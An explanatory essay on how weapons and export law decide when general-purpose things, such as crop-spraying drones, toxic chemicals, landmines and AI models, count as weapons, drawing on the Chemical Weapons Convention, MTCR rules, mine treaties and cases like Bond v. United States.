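# When a general-purpose thing counts as a weapon, from chemicals, mines and drones to AI models

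## What the law can look at when a thing has many uses

Weapons law and export law regulate many things that also have ordinary uses on farms and in factories and laboratories, including chemicals, aircraft, electronics and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models. Legislators, treaty negotiators and courts therefore need rules for deciding when such a thing counts as a weapon, or comes close enough to one that the state should control it. They have tried several kinds of rule, which can give different answers for the same object.

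A crop-spraying drone is one such object. It has a tank, a pump and nozzles, and it releases pesticide as it flies a programmed route over a field. On 24 March 2026 thieves took 15 Ceres Air C31 drones from a shipping company in Harrison, New Jersey. Each can spread 31 gallons (about 117 litres) over 15 acres in eight minutes, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Stolen NJ crop-dusting drones recovered*. *FBI 'spooked' by sophisticated theft of agricultural drones in New Jersey* (Murphy and Naylor, 2026) reported that the theft had revived an old fear of terrorists using crop dusters to spread chemical or biological agents. Police found the drones in a warehouse on 27 April.

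The New Jersey State Police, in a statement quoted by DroneXL (2026), called the stolen machines agricultural drones "due to their specified function as registered crop dusters". WABC's *15 stolen agricultural drones recovered at NJ warehouse* (2026) explained that they caused alarm because someone could program them to release dangerous chemicals along a GPS route. Both descriptions are accurate, but the police description was based on the drones' intended use, while the alarm was about what they could do.

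In this field, a drone is called a *platform*, a thing with many uses that can carry something else or have it fitted. Its *payload* is what it carries or delivers. Its *configuration* is how it is set up at a given moment, including any fuse, attachments, settings and connected software. Weapons law covers the design of some platforms, including drones, as well as payloads, although people often say it covers only the payload.

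### Six tests for one drone

A *design test* classifies a thing by what its maker built it to do. Officials infer this from the object, the drawings, the development records and the sales brochure. In *R v Vasili*, an English trial judge used an article's "functions and features" to infer the purpose it was made for.

How much a design test covers depends on its wording. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that have coordinated their export controls on missiles and drones since 1987. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines three phrases, from narrowest to broadest. Equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. It is "designed or modified" for a missile if development or modification has made it fit for that job, even if it can do others. A titanium-coated pump built for a missile meets this test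 even though it may also move corrosive fluids. Equipment is "capable of" a job if it is suitable for it, even if nobody has set it up for that job. For example, any memory circuit built to military specification is capable of working in a guidance system.

A *capability test* classifies a thing by what it could do, whatever its maker intended. The evidence is a measurement or a calculation. The annex defines a drone's range as the longest one-way distance it could fly on full fuel at its most economical speed and height, ignoring limits from radio links or operating rules. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the control by promising that customers will fly only short trips.

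People can still disagree about what a thing can do. In January 2006 Japanese police raided Yamaha Motor over exports of unmanned crop-dusting helicopters to China. Shinzo Abe, then chief cabinet secretary, said the helicopters could transport weapons of mass destruction, according to VOA's *Japanese Police Raid Yamaha Over Helicopter Sales to China*. The Japan Times' *Yamaha blunder shows firms lacking info are security risks* (2006) explained that Japan restricted such exports because the aircraft could serve as platforms for chemical weapons. Yamaha replied that it did not believe anyone could convert the model to military use, according to an AFP report carried by the Mail & Guardian. Yamaha had already sold nine to an aerial-photography firm in Beijing, and police raided it only after it tried to export a tenth.

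Under a *configuration test*, a drone's status depends on what is in its tank and what hangs from its frame at the time. Inspectors have to look at the right moment, since a person can empty or refill a tank in minutes. The MTCR annex avoids this problem by considering the tank and ignoring its contents. One entry covers any drone that can navigate by itself, or fly under control beyond its operator's sight, if it has an aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres or was designed or modified to take one. The annex gives crop-dusting pesticide as an example of an aerosol. A GPS-guided C31, with nearly six times that capacity, appears to fall squarely within the entry even when it stands empty in a barn. The United States made a similar change in 2004, adding drones "designed or modified for aerosol delivery" to its own control list (Federal Register, 2004).

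A *quantity test* is based on how much of a thing somebody holds. Weighing a stock is easier than knowing how much an honest holder would need, which for a pesticide depends on the crop, the acreage and the season. Quantity is seldom the only test, and the Chemical Weapons Convention combines it with intention. According to the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, its general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose.

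A *purpose test* depends only on intention, so the evidence concerns a person and may include messages, purchases, training flights or a false name on an order. In English criminal law, the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953* (1953) defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted" for causing injury, or one that its carrier intends to use that way. According to the judgment in Vasili, Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, found three categories in this definition. A dagger is made for causing injury, a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, and a hammer in the coat of a man on his way to a fight is intended for it. The definition therefore contains a design test, a configuration test and a purpose test, and prosecutors need to satisfy only one.

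Finally, the state can ask who is getting the thing and for what. Export officials use this *end-user test* in a *catch-all control*, a rule that covers unlisted goods because of their end use or end user. The main European example, Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821), requires a licence for unlisted goods when the authorities have told the exporter that the goods may be destined for certain uses, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Member states may go further. In Belgium, the Flemish and Walloon regions require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The seller then has to do most of the observing, for example by noticing that a customer with no farmland wants fifteen sprayers.

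### Harmless things caught, dangerous things missed

Officials can't directly answer whether a thing will help to hurt people, so each of these tests stands in for that question. A rule built on a stand-in can be over-inclusive and catch harmless things, or under-inclusive and miss dangerous ones. The terms come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies his work to new technology. Schauer's example is a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, but the limit is far easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely.

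For the drone, the errors look like this:

| Test | Harmless things it catches | Dangerous things it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A surplus military sprayer now working on a farm | A farm sprayer that someone fills with poison |
| Capability | Almost every large farm sprayer | Several sprayers just under the limit, flown together |
| Configuration | A farmer's tank of a legal but very toxic pesticide | A sprayer that stands empty until the hour of the attack |
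| Quantity | The stock of a large farming co-operative | A small amount of an extremely poisonous agent |
| Purpose | A person whose careless talk sounds like a plan | A person who plans and keeps quiet |
| End user | An honest buyer who resembles a suspect one | A buyer with a clean record, or a thief |

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the MTCR states cut their 20-litre figure to 5, they would miss fewer dangerous drones but burden more farmers. Drafters face the same trade-off when they combine tests. Joining tests with "or", as the 1953 Act does, covers more items than joining them with "and". With "and", fewer farmers need a licence, but more dangerous machines escape control.

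Thresholds also become outdated. In 1991 the United States controlled exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the threshold rose as ordinary computers improved, to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, 12,300 million in 1999 and, after three increases in 2000 alone, 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the rule burdened American sellers without stopping anyone determined. The rule stayed in force until 2006.

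### Dual use, and what a classification leads to

Officials use the term *dual-use* for things like the drone, in two senses that Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) distinguish in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. In American export rules, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. In biology, since the 2004 American Fink Report, the term has covered research that could reasonably yield knowledge or products that someone could divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The export sense contrasts civilian with military use, while the biology sense contrasts benefit with harm. A looser sense, covering any technology with good and bad uses, is too broad to be useful because it includes kitchen knives. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale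 harm.

The law can respond to a dual-use thing with a ban, a licence requirement or a duty to report. A ban forbids making or holding the thing at all, as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons do. A licence requirement allows the activity after an official has reviewed the case, which is the usual method of export control. A duty to report lets the holder act but requires them to inform the government. If the law covers an honest person by mistake, a ban takes away their livelihood, a licence requirement delays them by some weeks and a reporting duty makes them fill in a form. Lawmakers can therefore accept a cruder test when the consequence is lighter.

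### The parts of a deployed AI model

In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* found that no widely accepted multilateral regime explicitly listed advanced AI as dual-use, though several controlled software for weapons development and might cover AI indirectly. AI is hard to list partly because what people call "an AI" has several parts, and a list would have to name the ones it controls.

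An AI model is made up of *model weights*, numbers learned in training and stored in files that anyone with access can copy. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's weights, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A *downstream modifier* is someone who changes a model that another organisation built.

Tool access and scaffolding can be added without changing the weights. *Tool access* lets a model act through other software or equipment, such as a web browser, a code runner or laboratory machines. *Scaffolding* is the software around the model that plans, repeats steps, stores notes, calls the tools and coordinates several copies. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving certain help. Someone who copies the weights also copies any habit of refusing that the model learned in training, but not a filter that runs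 on the developer's servers. An *AI system* is the model together with its interface, tools and software, and the EU's AI Act sets different duties for models and for systems.

Regulators often judge a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train it. A 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips running nonstop would need about 116 days.

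This figure is convenient because developers know it before anyone has tested the model. But like the supercomputer threshold, it can become outdated. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. With gains like that, a model below the threshold today can match one that was above it a few years ago.

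### Why a general model has no single purpose

Regulators fall back on compute partly because a general model gives them little else to base rules on. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing how the two kinds of system are built. The builder of a task-specific system, such as one that screens tenants, starts with the task and collects examples with known answers. An official can therefore ask what the system is for and how well it does that task.

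A general model begins without any such task. Its builders hide words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill them in. To do that well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which also serves for writing stories, drafting contracts or debugging code. On this account, fine-tuning for a narrow job does not change that. It adjusts a working model, and the person doing it may not know how the model was built or have told its builder what the adjustment is for.

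The generality of AI models undermines the design test, because an official can learn nothing about weapons from "made to predict text". The purpose test has to be applied to each user separately. The capability test is also hard to apply, because results shift with the prompts, the fine-tuning and the application around the model. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047 on this ground. The Californian bill, since vetoed, would have made developers assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm before releasing it. The features that general models share across their uses are mostly technical, namely size and compute. As proxies for harm, these can miss a small bot that spreads false stories and catch a harmless climate model.

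They advise regulating uses and consequences, and relying on technical properties only when three conditions are met: rules that ignore the technology are impractical for the risk in question; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. They think AI help with biological weapons might meet these conditions.

The argument is stronger against some tests than others. The law can regulate a thing that has no single purpose. The 20-litre rule for drones, for example, applies to a sprayer whatever anyone means to do with it. But general models lack a quantity like litres that an official can read off the object and that stays the same when the owner connects something new. The design test may also work better than Wang and colleagues allow. Developers now deliberately train their models in chosen skills, especially programming, and the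 records of that training are evidence of what they built the models to do well, even if the models can do many other things.

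## Chemicals that are weapons only by purpose and quantity

Lawmakers had to deal with general-purpose chemicals long before AI models. Chlorine is used to purify water and make plastics and medicines, and armies have killed people with it since 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now binding on 193 states, bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. Its negotiators needed a definition that covered chlorine in a bomb and poisons not yet invented, but not chlorine at a waterworks. The definition, in Article II, combines most of the tests that can be applied to a drone.

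### Article II, clause by clause

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text that the OPCW publishes, defines a "toxic chemical" broadly, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Many ordinary substances meet this definition. The chemical's origin makes no difference, so ricin from castor beans counts as much as a synthetic nerve agent. Explosives are excluded because they injure by blast and heat, not chemical action. A "precursor" is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. Without a further condition, these two definitions would cover much of what a chemical company stores.

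The further condition is the purpose test. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals, which includes testing gas masks
- military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
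- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The ban covers all toxic chemicals except those intended for a permitted purpose. A state holding a toxic chemical without such a purpose therefore cannot claim an exemption, whether or not the chemical appears on a list. This is the core of the general purpose criterion.

Whether the use of tear gas is lawful depends on its purpose. Article II defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear shortly after exposure ends. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but Article I forbids soldiers to use the same canister as a method of warfare.

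The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This quantity test means a government cannot justify a stockpile just by declaring good intentions. A laboratory that tests masks needs only small amounts of nerve agent, so a warehouse full of it does not fit that purpose. On a literal reading, the holder must satisfy both the purpose and quantity conditions, so a huge unexplained stock would be a chemical weapon even if its owner meant no harm.

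The type of chemical can matter as much as the quantity. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia described this as law enforcement. In 2021 the convention's members decided that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes.

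For hardware, the negotiators used a design test instead. Munitions and devices are chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. So is equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with employing those munitions, such as a launcher that fires nothing else. Article II covers the chemical, the munition and the equipment "together or separately", so an empty shell built for sarin is a chemical weapon.

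There is good reason for the convention to test chemicals by purpose and munitions by design. A molecule of chlorine is the same whoever made it and for whatever purpose, so an inspector can't tell from the chemical alone whether it was meant as a weapon. A shell with a burster charge sized to spread liquid rather than fragments does give evidence of what it was designed for. A design test alone would have missed chlorine, and a purpose test alone would have allowed disputes over what a stack of empty sarin shells was for. However, the convention doesn't define "specifically designed", and nothing in Article II requires as strict a reading as the MTCR gives to "specially designed".

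Binary weapons keep two less toxic chemicals apart and let them react on the way to the target, so a state could claim that it held no poison. Article II therefore counts the ingredients as precursors. It also singles out a "key component", the precursor that does most to determine the toxicity of the final product and reacts rapidly with the others. The remaining ingredient may be an ordinary industrial chemical, so whether it counts as a weapon depends on its purpose and quantity.

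Equipment and buildings count as a "chemical weapons production facility" if anyone designed, constructed or used them for certain production or filling work at any time since 1 January 1946, so a plant built for another purpose can qualify through use alone. The definition excludes plants with a capacity of less than one tonne of the chemicals concerned. It also excludes plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output, provided that the state declares them and admits inspectors.

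### What the schedules do

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and people often mistake them for the definition of a chemical weapon. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, the chemicals in them reflect three considerations: toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial usefulness. A listing tells governments which plants they must declare to the OPCW and which ones its inspectors may visit. The thresholds are in the convention's Verification Annex:

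| Chemicals | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, sulphur mustard | 100 grams a year, for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kilograms a year (1 kilogram for the incapacitant BZ) | 1 tonne (10 kilograms for BZ) |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes |
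| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Many bulk products | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The tonnage thresholds rise with commercial use because inspectors could not visit every user of a chemical like phosgene. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian market, so a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for all permitted purposes. A plant counts the Schedule 2 chemicals it produces, processes or consumes, but only the Schedule 3 chemicals it produces.

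A plant that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics does not have to declare it under Schedule 3. One kilogram is a chemical weapon if someone keeps it to gas a railway carriage, because the general purpose criterion applies to any amount. The thresholds are used to decide how much attention inspectors should give a plant.

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. None of the convention's schedules listed the agent then, but it was still a chemical weapon because the attackers held a toxic chemical for a prohibited purpose. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, which changed the duties to declare and inspect but not the Salisbury poison's status as a weapon.

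Article II covers chlorine like any other toxic chemical, although chlorine is in none of the schedules and, because it is inorganic, plants that make it do not fall into even the last row of the table. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* gives chlorine gas as an example of a harmful chemical that the convention does not cover. It says the ban extends to chlorine only when someone uses it for the "exclusive purpose" of harming people, but the word "exclusive" does not appear in Article II.

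### Chlorine at Kafr Zeita

An attack in Syria shows how investigators can establish that an ordinary chemical in an ordinary container was used as a weapon. In its fifth report, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder near the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 (OPCW, 2026). The cylinder ruptured and released chlorine, which injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international fact-finding. The team does not decide criminal guilt.

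The cylinder was an industrial one, about 1.4 metres long, and stamps on its head gave a capacity of 160 kilograms of chlorine. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) issued a correction noting that such cylinders are "intended for multiple uses" and that the markings were not meant to indicate the origin or content of this one. The evidence for chlorine came from the cylinder's corrosion. Two laboratories independently found a high concentration of chloride in corrosion from inside the steel shell, and the outside was most corroded near the top, where gas had escaped.

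The evidence of purpose came from modifications to the cylinder. Photographs showed the remains of a metal cradle with a stabilising fin near the point of impact, and three witnesses described fins. A deep semicircular dent in the cylinder's head suggested that someone had fitted a solid steel disc over it as a nose cap. Both additions make a falling cylinder more likely to land nose first and break open. The valve's protective cap was missing, but the threads that hold it were undamaged, so it had not come off in the crash. Removing the cap makes it easier for the contents to escape, and the OPCW team treated its absence as an indication of "intentional weaponisation".

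Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chlorine was a chemical weapon because someone meant it to poison people. The munitions clause covers only hardware "specifically designed" to cause such harm. Nobody designed the gas cylinder for that purpose, but somebody did design the assembly of cylinder, fins and nose cap, which has no use at a waterworks, so the assembly seems to meet the test. If the crew had rolled a bare cylinder out of the helicopter, the cylinder would probably have fallen outside the munitions clause, but the chlorine inside would still have been a chemical weapon.

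### Thiodiglycol and the oversized stock

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in ballpoint pen inks and textile dyeing, and it is also a precursor of the blistering agent sulphur mustard, or mustard gas. During the Iran–Iraq war a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of it. He denied knowing what Iraq would do with it, but Dutch judges inferred his knowledge from the circumstances of the trade, and in 2007 an appeal court sentenced him to 17 years for complicity in war crimes. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist when he made the sales, so the prosecution relied on the laws of war. It still faced the evidential problem that Article II of the convention now creates, which is proving what the seller and the buyer intended for a lawful chemical.

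Suppose an ink maker consumes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. That is above the declaration threshold of 1 tonne and below the inspection threshold of 10, so the firm files a form each year and expects no routine visit. If it had 60 tonnes in its tanks, it would still declare 5, because the declared figure counts what the plant produces, processes or consumes, not what it stores. An official might notice the gap by comparing the country's imports with its declared consumption. Holding thiodiglycol is consistent with making ink, but holding twelve years' supply is not, unless the firm can explain it.

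An ink maker that holds more of a chemical than its production requires may have an innocent explanation. It may have bought a bankrupt competitor's stock at a discount, or planned a second factory and lost the loan. The quantity can show that ink production doesn't account for the whole stock, but not what the rest is for. An investigator would next check the company's ink formulas, customer orders, storage costs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the purchase. If these records support the company's explanation, there is less reason to suspect a weapons purpose.

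Concealment is stronger evidence because a firm that has honestly overstocked has little reason to hide it. False names on the shipping papers, relabelled drums or a customer that turns out to be an empty office all suggest that somebody knew the true purpose would not be accepted. But companies also hide things from tax inspectors and competitors. The inference is strongest when quantity, records and concealment all point to a weapons purpose and there is also a munition to carry the chemical or a plan to use it.

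A wrong inference can do great harm. In August 1998 the United States used cruise missiles to destroy the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which made medicines, citing a soil sample that it said contained a precursor of the nerve agent VX. A trace of a precursor is weak evidence of a stock, and even a stock would not prove that the factory meant to make weapons. American officials never released the sample for independent testing, and the case linking the plant to chemical weapons looked weaker as reporters examined it.

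### Bond v. United States

The convention requires each member to pass criminal laws against what it prohibits. The United States did so in 1998 by copying Article II's definition almost word for word into its criminal code. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a case in which prosecutors had applied that definition to a private quarrel.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic-based compound from her employer, bought a second chemical online, and went to the friend's home at least 24 times over several months to spread them on the friend's car door, letterbox and front doorknob. Both chemicals could kill at a high enough dose, though Bond apparently hoped only to cause a rash. The friend usually noticed the powder and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors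 charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

The prosecutors had a strong case on the statute's wording alone, because the chemicals were toxic and injuring a rival is not a peaceful purpose. But six justices held that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts will not read a federal law as taking over ordinary local crime unless Congress clearly says so, and that nobody would normally describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon. He added that the government's reading would turn the law into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime", under which a parent who thought of killing the children's neglected goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal offence.

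The other three justices agreed that Bond should win but rejected this reasoning. Justice Scalia thought the definition plainly covered her, because it contained no exception for small or domestic poisonings, and he would have held that applying the law to her exceeded Congress's powers. His is the more natural reading of the text. The majority relied on context, including earlier prosecutions under the statute. It noted that most of them had involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances, such as enough potassium cyanide to kill hundreds of people.

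The Court did not interpret the convention, so Article II is as broad as before. That breadth does less harm in a treaty than in a criminal code. Governments apply the treaty to each other's stockpiles and programmes, and would not demand an inspection over a chemical on a doorknob, but a prosecutor applying the same words can seek a prison sentence of any length. The majority in effect added a condition about scale and seriousness that the drafters had left out. It gave no numerical threshold, so the next defendant can't easily tell whether the law covers her conduct.

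### Fixed limits for explosives and exports

Other regulators have avoided that uncertainty by fixing numbers in advance. The EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives. It bars members of the general public from buying, possessing or using restricted substances above a set concentration. The limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12 per cent by weight, which is also the most that EU cosmetics law allows in hair products. Member states may license individuals for concentrations up to 35 per cent. The corresponding figures for nitric acid are 3 and 10 per cent.

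A shopkeeper can apply this rule by reading a label, and a customer with a stronger bottle has broken it whatever her purpose. Like other bright-line rules, it also catches people with innocent needs, such as hobbyists. The regulation reduces this problem by exempting people who buy for their trade or profession. The seller must then consider the customer as well as the label, and check that she really has such a trade.

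Some useful chemicals, such as the acetone in nail varnish remover, were too common for a limit, so they are on a second list that carries no ban. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving chemicals on either list within 24 hours. The warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to prove their identity, or insists on paying in an unusual way. An investigator would look for similar signs at the ink maker, but here the regulation makes shopkeepers look for them, and the consequence is a report instead of a conviction.

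Export controls lie between the two. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of about forty governments that have coordinated controls on chemical exports since 1985, after investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Its precursor list names specific chemicals, starting with thiodiglycol, and includes some that the convention's schedules omit, such as potassium fluoride. The EU applies the list but exempts many mixtures in which no listed chemical exceeds 30 per cent by weight, as well as consumer goods in retail packaging.

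An exporter needs a licence for a listed chemical, whatever its purpose. The official deciding whether to grant the licence then considers the purpose and asks who the customer is. In effect, the list determines which exports an official reviews. The convention's schedules work in much the same way for chemical plants. Neither the list nor the schedules replace the general purpose criterion, because someone can always choose a chemical that no list contains.

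### The Convention and AI models

In March 2026, a group of 15 experts who had spent 2025 studying AI for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI tools can help find reaction routes, choose reagents and improve reaction conditions. Making a chemical agent used to require long practical experience with these tasks, as well as access to materials and equipment, and the group concluded that the tools can lower the barrier. Its evidence included a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated thousands of highly toxic molecules.

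Some of the group's concerns are about the schedules. It reported that thousands of possible relatives of known agents fall outside current controls, and that planning software could find synthesis routes that use only unscheduled precursors. These gaps, which it called "blind spots" in verification, weaken declaration and inspection. But a new agent made to poison people is a chemical weapon from the day it is made, as the Salisbury agent was. The group recommended that the OPCW use the same kinds of tool to find the gaps before others do.

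Customers can now send instructions over the internet to an automated laboratory that handles all the materials, so officials who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of the activity. The group therefore proposed a list of digital warning signs, including unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, anonymised access for sensitive requests and rapid work on novel precursors without a legitimate context. It also discussed identity checks, filters and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. As with the shopkeeper's checklist, some honest people will show these warning signs, and toxicologists will often show them.

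The OPCW's working group on AI stated that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though the group thought it could contribute to certification standards. None of the group's 16 recommendations would classify a model as a chemical weapon or amend Article II. In its slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group described its analysis as "policy-neutral" and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

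As written, the definition seems to exclude an AI model. Its weights are numbers, and a molecular structure in a computer file is not a toxic chemical until somebody makes it. A model does not release anything, so it is not a munition. The closest fit is the clause on equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" employing chemical munitions. A program written only to control the release from a chemical warhead might qualify if "equipment" includes software, which Article II leaves open. A general model would not qualify because it is not "specifically designed" for that use, and help with chemistry comes too early in the process to count as employment. An automated laboratory could become a production facility through use alone, but only if it could make a tonne or more of the chemicals concerned.

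The convention applies much more easily to the people involved. Article I, which NACWC reproduces, forbids member states to develop chemical weapons or to assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. Governments must apply these prohibitions to people on their territory. A chemist who designs an agent with a model's help is developing a weapon, just as he would be if he used a textbook. Someone who adapts a model for him, knowing the plan, is assisting. The case for assistance is far weaker against a company that releases a general model without knowing of any plan, but Article I does not specify what a helper must know, so national criminal law has to.

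Commentators disagree about how much this leaves uncovered. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, in Modern Diplomacy, argues that the convention assumes controlling toxins, precursors and chemical plants is enough, while AI moves the risk into algorithms, datasets and models. This is a fair description of the inspection system, but it overlooks Articles I and II, which cover intentions and assistance. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) is more reassuring, arguing that existing controls on chemical agents would limit or prevent the making of whatever a model proposed. That is true as long as attackers have to obtain and handle materials under observation, but the working group's findings about remote laboratories give reason to doubt that they always will.

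*Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (Ghionis, 2025) is a statement to the treaty's members on behalf of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons. Ghionis looked beyond the laboratory and asked how AI might affect radicalisation, logistics, targeting and the disinformation that hides who was responsible. He also warned of "creeping legitimisation", in which AI applications blur the boundary between permitted and prohibited work.

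A defence laboratory may use a model to predict which unknown compounds would be most poisonous, so that it can build detectors for them. This is a protective purpose under Article II, but an attacker would want the same predictions. With nerve agent, the condition on types and quantities helps to distinguish the laboratory from the attacker, because testing detectors takes far less of it than attacking a city. Quantity does not help with a model, because the laboratory and the attacker each need only one copy of the weights.

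## Mines and booby-traps classified by how they are set off

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical's status depends largely on what its holder intends, but intentions matter much less for landmines. Two treaties from the 1990s classify a mine mainly by what makes it explode, because a buried mine goes off under whoever steps on it, including a child years after the war. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians.

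### "Designed" and "primarily designed"

The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, bans its members from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Article 2 (United Nations Mine Action Service, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*) defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded" when somebody touches it, comes close to it or is simply there, with the result that at least one person is killed, hurt or disabled.

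The treaty does not ban mines designed to stop tanks and trucks. Armies often fit these mines with an anti-handling device, an extra trigger that fires when an enemy soldier tries to lift or defuse the mine. Because a person sets off that trigger, the basic definition might have banned every anti-vehicle mine that has one. Under Article 2, therefore, a mine designed for vehicles "as opposed to a person" does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. The article defines such a device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

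UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off. A mine built to stop trucks that also catches people on foot could be "designed" for both, but it is "primarily designed" for trucks, so the protocol's rules on anti-personnel mines do not apply to it. Those rules are also milder than the Mine Ban Treaty's. They allow an army to use anti-personnel mines that mine detectors can find, provided the mines either destroy and deactivate themselves or lie inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers watch.

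As written, both definitions depend on how the device is designed, not on what the person laying the mine wants. In practice, governments have had to decide what "designed" means for devices that can be set off in more than one way.

### The Claymore

The American M18 Claymore is a directional mine that soldiers place on the ground facing the enemy. It contains 682 grams of C4 explosive and throws 700 steel balls in a 60-degree arc, up to two metres high, according to the National Academies. A soldier can fire it by sending a current to an electric blasting cap, normally after seeing who is in front of it. Soldiers can also fit the same mine with a mechanical fuse and a tripwire, so that it fires when somebody walks into the wire.

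Human Rights Watch's *Claymore Mines* (2002) explains that the Mine Ban Treaty permits Claymores fired by a soldier and prohibits those fired by a tripwire, whatever the mine is called. The United States originally classified the Claymore as an anti-personnel mine however it was fired, and the back of its plastic case was stamped "APERS Mine".

Amended Protocol II also separates the two uses. A Claymore that a soldier places by hand and fires on command seems to be one of the protocol's "other devices", a category for hand-placed munitions that work manually, by remote control or on a timer. A Claymore with a tripwire is an anti-personnel mine, but the protocol relaxes its fencing rule for mines that stand on or above the ground and throw fragments across less than 90 degrees. A unit may use such a mine without a fence for up to 72 hours if it stays right beside the mine and keeps civilians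 away. A tripwired Claymore that the Mine Ban Treaty forbids can therefore be lawful for an army whose state has accepted only the protocol.

The word "designed" alone makes this split hard to derive. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006) points out that manufacturers often pack both firing options with the mine. The designers clearly intended both, so a treaty that banned every mine designed to allow a tripwire would ban the whole stock. Members have instead applied something close to a configuration test, in which a Claymore's status depends on the fuse attached to it.

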